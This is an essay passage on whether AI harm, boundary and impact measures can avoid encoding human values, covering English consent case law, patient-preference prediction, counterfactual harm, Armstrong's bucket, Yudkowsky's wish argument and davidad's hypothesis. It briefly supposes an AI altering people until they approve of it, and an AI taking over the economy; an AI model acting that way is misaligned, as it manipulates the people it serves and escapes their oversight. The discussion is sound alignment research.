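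When someone can't be asked for consent, the size of the benefit may not be enough to justify injuring them. The philosopher and legal scholar Seana Shiffrin contrasts two cases. A rescuer who has to break an unconscious man's arm to save his life does nothing wrong. It is much harder to defend breaking a man's arm in the course of giving him a fortune he never asked for, even if the money more than makes up for the injury. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) says more generally that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing benefits that are as large or larger, although standard models treat harms and benefits as symmetrical.

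A measure that adds up bits of power lets a bit gained cancel a bit lost, which is the symmetry Shiffrin objects to. One could replace it with a rule that nobody may cross a boundary without consent except to prevent a greater harm. That would allow the rescue and forbid forcing a brain implant on a healthy man. But the rule requires distinguishing between removing a harm and adding a benefit, and it isn't obvious which of these describes an operation that gives hearing to someone born deaf. The rule would also permit what Edith did, since she prevented further damage to Farad's organs, unless it also required her to wake him.

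### Jostling, sterilisation and a severed ear

English judges have decided many cases of this kind, and their decisions show that an act can be lawful without consent, or unlawful despite it. These are legal rulings, but most of the reasons the judges give are moral.

The simplest case is jostling. In English law, any touching of another person, however slight, can be a battery, yet people bump into each other all day. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), Robert Goff mentioned supermarkets, underground stations, busy streets, and parties where somebody seizes your hand or slaps your back. Judges used to explain that people who go to such places impliedly consent to being bumped. Goff preferred a general exception for contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life". As Lord Goff, he called the implied consent explanation artificial in the House of Lords decision *Re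 F* (1989), since babies and people with severe mental disorders get jostled too and can't consent to it.

This exception resembles davidad's idea that ordinary influences don't pierce a boundary, but it depends on what is acceptable, not just what is common. Tapping someone on the sleeve to get their attention is lawful, but gripping their arm to hold them back generally isn't. According to Lord Goff, the exception doesn't cover medical treatment, even for minor ailments. Surgery therefore needs some other justification, however routine it is.

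Implied consent also cannot override a refusal. In *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2023), the High Court upheld the conviction of a man who had grabbed his partner by the shoulders and taken her towards his car. He said that she was extremely drunk, that it was pitch black and that he wanted to get her home safely, but he admitted he knew she didn't want to go. His lawyer argued that implied consent can survive an actual refusal, as when somebody stops a person from jumping off a tall building. Mrs Justice Steyn replied that he could not rely on implied consent once he knew she refused, even if he thought he was doing what was best for her. She accepted that one might override the wishes of a person about to jump, but thought the rescuer would more likely claim to be acting in defence of another.

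In *Re F*, the House of Lords had to decide whether doctors could lawfully sterilise a 36-year-old woman who could not consent because of a mental disability. A lawyer opposing the operation pointed out that it was irreversible and would interfere with normally working organs. By a test of normal function, it was an injury. The judges nevertheless held that it could be lawful because the aim was to serve her best interests. Lord Goff based this on necessity. Someone who drags a man out of the path of a vehicle does no wrong, and neither does a surgeon who amputates an unconscious passenger's limb to free him from a wrecked train.

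Lord Goff required that it be impracticable to communicate with the person, and that the action be one a reasonable person would take in that person's best interests. Lord Griffiths thought sterilisation should also be unlawful without a court's approval, because carers might seek it for their own convenience. The other judges recommended that doctors ask a court beforehand but did not require it. Parliament has since put most of the law on treating patients who cannot consent into the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

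Some injuries are unlawful even when the injured person consents. In *R v BM* (2018), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a tattooist who had cut off one customer's ear, removed another's nipple and split a third's tongue, all without anaesthetic. The prosecution accepted that all three had consented. The court held that their consent was no defence, and the tattooist went to prison for 40 months, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley.

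A surgeon may remove an ear for medical reasons, and the wound may look much like one left by a tattooist. A plastic surgeon who saw photographs agreed that the tattooist had cut the skin cleanly but thought the stitching was below a surgeon's standard. The judges considered the quality of the work immaterial and paid more attention to the safeguards that the customers had gone without. The man who lost his ear had signed a form stating that he knew there were risks, had chosen freely and would not hold the "artist" responsible. A cosmetic surgeon would have met him at least twice, explained the possible complications, watched for signs of mental disorder and given him two weeks to change his mind.

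Yet the court did not find the customers' consent invalid. It reasoned that consent doesn't excuse serious injury unless the case falls within an accepted exception. Surgery is one, and Lord Mustill had pointed out in an earlier case that consent can't fully explain why. A surgeon needs consent, but much surgery goes well beyond what consent alone could excuse. He concluded that proper medical treatment is "in a category of its own". Boxing, tattooing and ritual circumcision are also exceptions, and the Court of Appeal admitted that no general test covers them all. Adding another would require a value judgement, which the court left to Parliament.

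Somebody who cares more about autonomy could think the tattooist did nothing wrong, since his customers got what they asked for. The court granted that a customer could lawfully have cut off his own ear. Whichever view is right, an observer could not work out the list of exceptions from the injuries, even with a record of who agreed to them.

### When the patient can't be asked

Lord Goff's requirements are easy to apply to the woman who arrived at a hospital unconscious after a car crash. Nobody can ask her for consent, and a reasonable person acting in her interests would operate to save her life but would not take one of her kidneys for someone else. Lord Goff added that if she will soon wake up, the surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before then and leave the longer-term decisions to her.

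That rule about waiting seems well suited to a cautious machine, because it keeps the choice open for the person who should make it. Someone must still decide what is in the patient's interests when treatment can't wait, even if it is an amputation that can't be undone. Lord Goff also said that nobody may intervene against a person's known wishes, so far as the person could form them rationally. A measure based on survival would leave those wishes out, as it did with the woman who refused a transfusion.

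Survival may be a poor guide to what a patient would want, even if they have left no instructions. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which most seriously ill patients rated some survivable conditions as equal to or worse than death, including incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and needing care from others. In another study, the orders in patients' medical records matched their stated wishes about end-of-life care only 30.2 per cent of the time.

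Doctors therefore often try to work out what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into the factual question of what the patient would have decided if able, and the moral claim that one should act on the answer. Most people leave no written instructions, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out, and the instructions that do exist often don't cover the situation that arises. So doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen.

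### How well relatives guess

Because unconscious patients can't say what they want, researchers test relatives' predictions with people who are well enough to answer. They describe imaginary illnesses, ask each person what they would choose, and separately ask a relative to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers. Relatives were right 68 per cent of the time, a figure that *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* also reports. Representatives chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a similar median of 71 per cent for studies involving dementia and other losses of mental capacity, with results from 33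 to 100 per cent.

These percentages can overstate how well relatives know what patients want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study of 200 pairs of patients and relatives who considered what to do after a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, relatives correctly predicted the patient's answer 96 per cent of the time. But 97.5 per cent of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right slightly more often.

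A statistic called kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the predictions achieve. Zero means they are no better than chance, and 1 means they are perfect.

Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the drug example, chance agreement is about 95.1 per cent, because both groups nearly always said yes. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / 0.049, or about 0.18. When the alternative to the drug was a clinical trial whose design changes as results come in, kappa was −0.02, so knowing the patient did not raise agreement above chance.

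The evidence is mixed on whether families predict more accurately after talking about the subject. In one of the dementia studies, relatives who had discussed it earlier were considerably more accurate, and in another, relatives predicted better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher. The larger review found no significant improvement from discussion. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that talking about the end of life mainly makes relatives less likely to answer that they don't know. If so, some families become more confident after these conversations but no more accurate.

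Patients' wishes also change. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 per cent of patients change theirs in ways that could not have been predicted, so even a perfect record of what someone said last year might not match what they would say today.

### Predicting the answer with AI

Researchers have started to ask whether software could predict these wishes better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed it in 2014, proposing a statistical model that would use large surveys to predict what patients like the one being treated usually want.

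*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents three working models that predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They were built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model was trained on demographic facts, another on information likely to be in a medical record, and the third on richer information about personal preferences. All three did better than the person's own partner, and accuracy reached 70.6 per cent. Even at that accuracy, about three in ten predictions about a life-or-death decision are wrong.

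Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more individual version, in which a language model learns from the patient's writing or other information about them. They had not finished building and testing it when they wrote. They are encouraged by a study in which a model personalised with interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85 per cent accuracy, which is close to how consistently people answer the same questions two weeks apart.

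Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI agent to represent them in planning their future care, and found 86.7 per cent agreement with it. But the participants could still speak for themselves and had just spent a workshop teaching the agent their views, so the result is little evidence of how well an agent would represent a patient who arrives unconscious and has never trained one. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes a broader objection to the whole approach. If a patient has left relevant evidence of their wishes, doctors and relatives can read it in context, and if there is no such evidence, the model cannot be personalised. This seems to overlook cases where the evidence is scattered across twenty years of messages, which no relative could have time to read before an urgent operation.

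Even a very accurate prediction of consent is not consent. If a model predicts with 99 per cent confidence that a waking patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon still has to ask her, because she is entitled to refuse, however unlikely that is. The prediction is useful only when she can't answer, as evidence of what she would have wanted. It can settle the factual part of substituted judgment but not the moral part. A machine that makes such predictions also has to estimate preferences, which the boundary theorist hoped to avoid.

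### Asking afterwards

A machine that couldn't get permission in advance could ask for it later. It would treat the patient, wait for her to recover and count the crossing as a violation only if she objected. This looks like a way to respect people's wishes without predicting them.

Earp and colleagues raise two difficulties with relying on patients' answers after they recover. Patients who die or never regain capacity can't answer. Those who recover may answer differently than they would have before, and a severe illness or its treatment can change someone so much that it may be unclear whether the same person is answering. Similar problems came up with teaching, where an AI that needed only a person's final approval had a reason to change the person until they approved.

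How much an approval proves depends on whether the patient would have given it anyway. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient would have agreed to a treatment. The table shows invented figures for two treatments.

| | Treatment that leaves attitudes alone | Treatment that makes people contented |
|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed, and later approve | 90% | 98% |
| Would have refused, and later approve | 30% | 90% |
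| All patients who later approve | 60% | 94% |
| Chance that an approving patient would have agreed | 75% | 52% |
| Chance that an objecting patient would have agreed | 12.5% | about 17% |

The contented patients approve far more often, but we can learn almost nothing from their approval, because those who would have refused approve nearly as often as those who would have agreed. An objection is still strong evidence, because the patient objects even though the treatment makes approval more likely. A hospital that published only its approval rate would therefore look best when it used the treatment whose approvals are least informative.

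A patient's approval can still count for something when the treatment caused it. Suppose a severely depressed man refuses treatment because he is sure that nothing can help. The doctors treat him anyway, and three months later he is grateful. The treatment caused his gratitude, but it may have done so by restoring his ability to judge his situation. A drug that only made him agreeable would make him say the same thing. To find out which happened, we would have to test his reasoning on other subjects, check whether he can still criticise the people who treated him, and ask whether his reasons for approving are true. Those tests require the same standards of truth and openness to evidence that teaching did, as well as a view about which of his states of mind has the authority to decide.

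Better evidence comes from asking people before the treatment can change them. Earp and colleagues suggest recording the wishes of people who are close to losing capacity, then comparing these with predictions and, where relevant, with what they want after recovery. This could show how often later approval agrees with earlier wishes, though it can't settle what any particular unconscious patient wants.

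People can also be glad of a result but object to how somebody brought it about. Farad may be delighted that his organs have recovered and still think Edith should have woken him.

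## How much of a value specification comes back in

Every repair so far has needed something that counting bits cannot provide. The survival test needs a timescale, the function test needs reference classes, and valid consent depends on what the patient understood. Critics can say that each repair relies on human values without saying so, and that the boundary theorist might as well have started with values.

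This charge combines a modest claim, that each repaired measure has some value content, with a much stronger one, that each needs a full value specification. A full value specification is a formal statement of what is good or bad for people that is complete enough for a machine to act on. A measure could have some value content and still be far easier to write down than everything people care about.

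It also matters whether the designers or the machine need the information about what people value. The people who set a speed limit have to weigh shorter journeys against deaths, but a speedometer works without any information about what drivers want. Similarly, engineers make a value judgement when they decide to protect survival, but their machine can then calculate life expectancy without information about anyone's wishes. The survival test is therefore not value-laden in the strict sense, even if the decision to use it is debatable.

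### Two treatments with the same survival rate

A definition of harm that openly uses values gives some idea of how much value content is needed. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

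The survival rates are the same, but half of the people killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered without it. It therefore harms 10 per cent of patients, while Treatment 1 harms nobody. Richens and colleagues define harm as

Harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Here U(actual) is the utility of what happens to a patient, and U(default) is the utility of what would have happened to them under some default action, such as no treatment. Benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the results are as follows.

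| | Survival rate | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Anyone who looks only at average results will be indifferent between the treatments. To express the usual medical preference for Treatment 1, Richens and colleagues subtract harm a second time, multiplied by λ, which represents how averse the decision-maker is to causing it. With λ = 1, Treatment 2 would have to cure about 87 per cent of patients to be as good as Treatment 1.

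The utility function in this example contains a single bit of value information, namely that survival is better than death. That bit is enough to separate the healer from the poisoner, and the relabelling argument showed that purely informational measures can't do this. If the bit were reversed, the two treatments would count as harming 30 and 40 per cent of patients, because every life saved would count as a loss.

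The definition also needs a causal model, since no trial can show what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. A trial of either treatment would find that 80 per cent of patients survive with it and 50 per cent without it, which is compatible with any rate of harm from 0 to 20 per cent. To narrow that range, doctors have to know how the treatment works, which may be very difficult but has nothing to do with values.

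The default action is harder to classify. A doctor who does nothing harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but harms 30 per cent of patients if the default is Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing the default to suit the question, for example a placebo when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging negligence.

In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return whose mean and standard deviation are both $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she gets, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. Suppose that utility equals money. If the default is to leave the investment alone, the trade does no harm, but cancelling does an expected harm of about $51, because Alice would often have received more than $80. If the default is to hold the money in cash, cancelling does no harm,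 but the trade does an expected harm of about $27. The assistant's choice between the two actions therefore depends on which default somebody gave it.

### Harm below a default level

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than this default.

Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp, having mistaken it for a nearby rebel camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway, so a simple comparison with what would have happened if the drone had done nothing shows no harm. They use a more refined definition of causation that allows some actual facts to be held fixed. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed no one, the bomb caused the deaths, and being killed is worse than any plausible default outcome.

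A default level also works for the case of the passer-by who rescued a swimmer and then locked him in a cellar. If the default is being free, locking him up harms him, even though he would have drowned without the rescue. But someone has to decide that freedom is the right default for a man whose life has just been saved, and that is a judgement about what people are entitled to. The case of the doctor who offered to treat a woman only if she joined a drug trial required the same kind of judgement.

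People often disagree about the default. Suppose an AI system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses a patient's brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results that policy could have produced. Beckers and colleagues see such disagreement as a feature of their definition and analyse disputes about euthanasia in the same way. Knowing exactly what the two sides disagree about would help a court, but a machine needs a default before it acts, and the definition does not provide one.

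A more recent objection is that comparing treatments by counterfactual harm can produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in a paper also titled *Counterfactual Harm*, invent an example with three ways of treating latent tuberculosis. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from worst (1) to best (6).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
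| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less extensive resistance (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with nothing, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with nothing than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Most patients would end up worse off than with no treatment.

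This version of harm counts how many patients do worse but not how much worse they do. Richens and colleagues count both. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5, so benefit and harm are equal in any comparison of two. A doctor with any aversion to harm would stick with the default treatment, whichever it was, because switching would harm some patients for no average gain. Counting both avoids the circle but gives the default even more influence.

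Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which can't rank treatments in a circle. But average utility doesn't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2, and it needs more value information than their count of harmed patients does. A ranking of outcomes is no longer enough, because somebody has to decide how much worse death is than drug-resistant tuberculosis.

### The bucket beside the pool

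Measures of an AI's impact on the world face a similar problem, although many of their designers hoped to avoid utilities. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks it is hard for such a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do things worth doing. He expects the first two goals together to conflict strongly with the third.

It is easy to get any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness. A rule that forbids every action is objective and safe, and a rule that forbids nothing is objective and leaves the AI as useful as it was. A correct and complete statement of human values would be safe and useful, but not objective. Boundary measures face the same conflict. A strict ban on infiltration is objective and would prevent many attacks, but it would also prevent the AI from performing surgery. Giving equal weight to each goal a person can attain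 allows more kinds of help, but it also allows some abductions.

Stuart Armstrong argued for the same conclusion with the example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether an action is reversible depends on which differences matter to people, so a rule that the robot should avoid irreversible actions depends on that too. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can easily reverse the spill by refilling the bucket from the pool. If someone has carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, reversing the spill takes a lot of work. If the bucket holds the last bathwater of a woman's dead husband, the spill can't be reversed.

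The robot can't play it safe by always going around the bucket. Nearly every action is irreversible in some respect, so a robot that avoided anything that might matter to somebody could do nothing.

One reply is that important differences usually have physical consequences. If the salt balance is wrong, the industrial process fails, and a robot could predict that without knowing anyone's preferences. This reply works for the salt but not for the bathwater. The main consequence of spilling the bathwater is the widow's grief, which a robot can predict only if it knows what the water means to her.

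Armstrong thought that low-impact designs need some information about human preferences, because of cases like the bucket. They don't need all human values, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact. For example, an atheist and a monk may disagree about how to live, but presumably neither wants a robot to flood the house.

Krakovna, who shares Shah's doubt, told AXRP that keeping values out may not be very important. Designers could put information about preferences into how the machine represents the world or how it weights different options. The machine can't protect the salt content if its model doesn't record it, so even a list of states favours some preferences over others. Weights do this more openly, since a designer could give a high weight to the option of keeping the bathwater and almost none to the option of keeping ordinary water.

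She acknowledged that if designers need to learn human preferences anyway, measuring impact may be no easier than learning values in general. She thought, without being certain, that a separate term for low impact might make the machine's objective easier to interpret. Engineers could read the weight the term gives to the bathwater and correct it, whereas the same judgement might be very hard to find inside one large function that covered everything. This advantage is modest and depends on the term staying short enough for someone to read.

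### Getting someone out of a burning building

The best-known argument that value content can't stay small is Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which predates all of these measures. He imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has a device that brings about any outcome they describe, and they ask it to get their mother as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If they had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen out of a window and broken her neck.

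Asking for her to survive would not be enough, because she might survive with terrible burns. Asking for her to be healthy would not be enough either, because a monster might carry her out and leave her traumatised, or a wormhole might drop her on a desert island far from everyone she knows. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Each test of benefit from medicine and rescue would rule out some of these outcomes. The explosion counts as a breach under infiltration, but so does the grip of a firefighter who carries the mother out unconscious. The firefighter's rescue passes the survival test, while the explosion and the fall fail it. A test of normal function rules out the burns, and a count of attainable goals rules out the desert island if the list of goals includes seeing her family. The monster might still pass all of these tests if she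 recovered from the fright. Each further test rules out another bad rescue but needs another input, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

The amount of value information involved can vary enormously. Specifying whether survival is better than death takes one bit, and ranking six tuberculosis outcomes takes about 9.5. Suppose we describe a rescue by twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether the mother is burned and whether the dog survives. Ranking all the combinations would take about 19.5 million bits if the ranking followed no pattern. Human judgements follow patterns, so the real figure must be far lower. Yudkowsky claims only that the shortest description of all a person's judgements is finite but not small.

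His argument is about a wish, though, and a boundary rule is a prohibition. The device searches every possible path to its goal and may sacrifice anything the wish leaves out. A prohibition alone gives a machine nothing to pursue, and a machine that does nothing will not blow up a building. The argument applies once the machine also has a task, because it will then look for the best way to do the task without breaking the prohibitions. So how complete the prohibitions have to be depends on how hard the machine searches and how much of the world it can affect.

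### Machines that already understand the wish

Modern language models would correctly predict that nobody in that situation wants an explosion. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected, because GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and in words that people could check. He expected that engineers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answer as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that such a function would make a machine pursue them.

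Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people want. In a note added to the essay in 2024, he says its argument is about how complex human values are. That complexity matters because engineers have to get those values into the machine's goals as well as its knowledge, and he thinks getting them into its goals is much harder.

Others argued about how much a model's answers help. One participant noted that the instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good is very short, so perhaps a full value specification no longer needs many bits. Another answered that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask what is good is just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. But this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that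 makes it and can draw on the same information.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) agrees with Barnett, with some reservations. The essay argues that engineers can now convey what they mean and value to a computer in plain English, which nobody could do ten years earlier. In one of its examples, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and the model tells the child to ask their parents. The essay calls alignment tractable but not solved, because users can still trick models into ignoring their values, and somebody still has to choose good values.

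Davidad's change of mind about language models also shows in his forecasts. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. The article also quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't yet really superhuman. Leike was judging the models of the time, and his worry about superhuman models applies more strongly as models improve.

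A boundary measure's need for value judgements matters less if a model can supply them easily. A night watchman could use the model to judge whether an incision was surgery or assault. But a separate measure was appealing partly because it might keep people safe even if the machine had learned human values wrongly. A measure that relies on the same model to define harm is likely to fail in the same cases.

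Yudkowsky's reply is in one way better for the boundary theorist than Barnett's argument. If the hard part is making a machine care about a complicated target, a simple target has an advantage even when the machine understands the complicated one perfectly. That advantage matters only if the simple target is enough to keep people safe.

### A rule weaker than all of ethics

Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is a conjecture that such a target exists. (Deontic means concerning duties and prohibitions.) He proposes that people could find a set of features that they understand and that a machine could check in a model of the future. Each feature scores zero at best and goes negative when something goes wrong. He conjectures that humanity very probably survives if all the scores are close to zero, and that getting them there is feasible with technology within the reach of science.

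He describes the property he is looking for as lying somewhere between two others:

all the principles humanity would endorse on reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ not everyone is killed

The arrows mean "implies". Any future that satisfies all of humanity's considered principles also satisfies Q, and no future that satisfies Q involves killing everyone. Q could therefore be much simpler than human values, since it can leave out most of what makes life good.

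A future that satisfies all our considered principles would presumably include some surgery, and certainly some teaching and rescue. If Q says that nobody's boundary is ever crossed, such a future violates Q and the first arrow fails. Q must then either distinguish help from harm or restrict only what the AI does, leaving surgeons free to operate. The second option needs much less information about values, but a night watchman can't use it if it also has to stop people from attacking each other.

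The second arrow needs both boundaries and davidad's short list of separate goals, such as clean air and clean water. Choosing those goals is a value judgement, but an easy one to agree on. Chemists can also test water without asking anyone what they want. The list would meet Armstrong's condition that people with very different values could accept it.

A mathematical result gives some support to keeping the list short. Nayebi, in *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, models alignment as a conversation in which N people and machines exchange messages until they approximately agree about M objectives. Even if all of them reason perfectly, the number of bits they need in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

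M × N² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the disagreement they can tolerate. If everything else stays the same, reducing 1,000 values to 5 lowers this minimum by a factor of 200. The cost can also grow exponentially with the number of states of the world that matter, if the participants have limited computing power, so a coarser description of the world can save even more than a shorter list of values.

A reader suggested that a language model's training data might already supply nearly all the bits, so engineers would only need to identify the right part of what the model has learned. Nayebi answered that identifying that part means resolving the same ambiguity, so the information still has to come from somewhere. The reader agreed but thought that bits are much easier to get from training data than from people. Both points seem right, and the second makes the bound less discouraging in practice.

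Nayebi's own short list is for corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. It has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Success at the task can't make up for failing a higher objective. Another reader wanted a rule against killing everyone, and Nayebi replied that it would fit under irreversible effects. But that objective also has to deal with Armstrong's bucket, so even this list needs some account of which changes matter. The bound shows that short lists are less demanding, but it doesn't settle whether boundaries belong on one.

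The critic who expected membranes to reduce to implied consent also claimed that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane can both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. Another reader argued that a membrane would miss some harms, such as isolating people or killing their families.

One answer is to give groups boundaries as well. A family would have its own boundary, so killing a father would cross his family's boundary as well as his own. But criminal gangs would also have boundaries, and so would companies that a competitor might drive out of business, so somebody has to decide how much weight each boundary gets. One contributor who favoured such weights did not think they would remove the need to work out what humanity wants, but expected boundaries to be a necessary part of any good answer.

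The failures of infiltration, decision rules and the other measures support the critic's unproved claim. They are weaker evidence against davidad's hypothesis, which requires much less than a definition that guarantees each person's safety. An AI that secretly hurts somebody's friends does serious harm that boundaries miss, but that harm need not threaten humanity's survival. Leventov's example of an AI that takes over the economy and then stops maintaining it is more relevant. A positive goal of keeping people fed would cover that case, and the hypothesis depends on such cases being few enough for people to think of them all in advance.

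### What each measure had to be told

The table separates the facts and modelling choices each measure needs from the judgements about what matters. The division is rough, because the choice of states or time horizon can also favour some values over others.

| Measure | Facts and modelling choices | Judgements about what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | States, channels, probabilities, a way of combining moments | None in the calculation |
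| Prediction error | States, channels, a baseline without the act | Which abilities the ordinary model includes |
| Opening by the decision rule | States, channels, what counts as opening | None in the calculation |
| Survival | States that count as continuing, horizon | That continuing is what matters |
| Normal function | Statistics on how parts work | Reference classes, and the goals that functions serve |
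| Truth and openness | Facts about the subject, rules of probability | Which beliefs to score |
| Retained ability | Exam results, baseline | Which skills to test |
| Empowerment | Actions, sensors, horizon | How to weigh one person against another |
| Attainable goals | A model of behaviour, horizon or discount, baseline | The list of goals, and how to weigh people |
| Consent | What the person said, knew and understood | Standards for information, capacity and pressure |
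| Counterfactual harm, Richens and colleagues | Causal model | Utilities, default action |
| Harm below a default, Beckers and colleagues | Causal model | Utilities, default utility |
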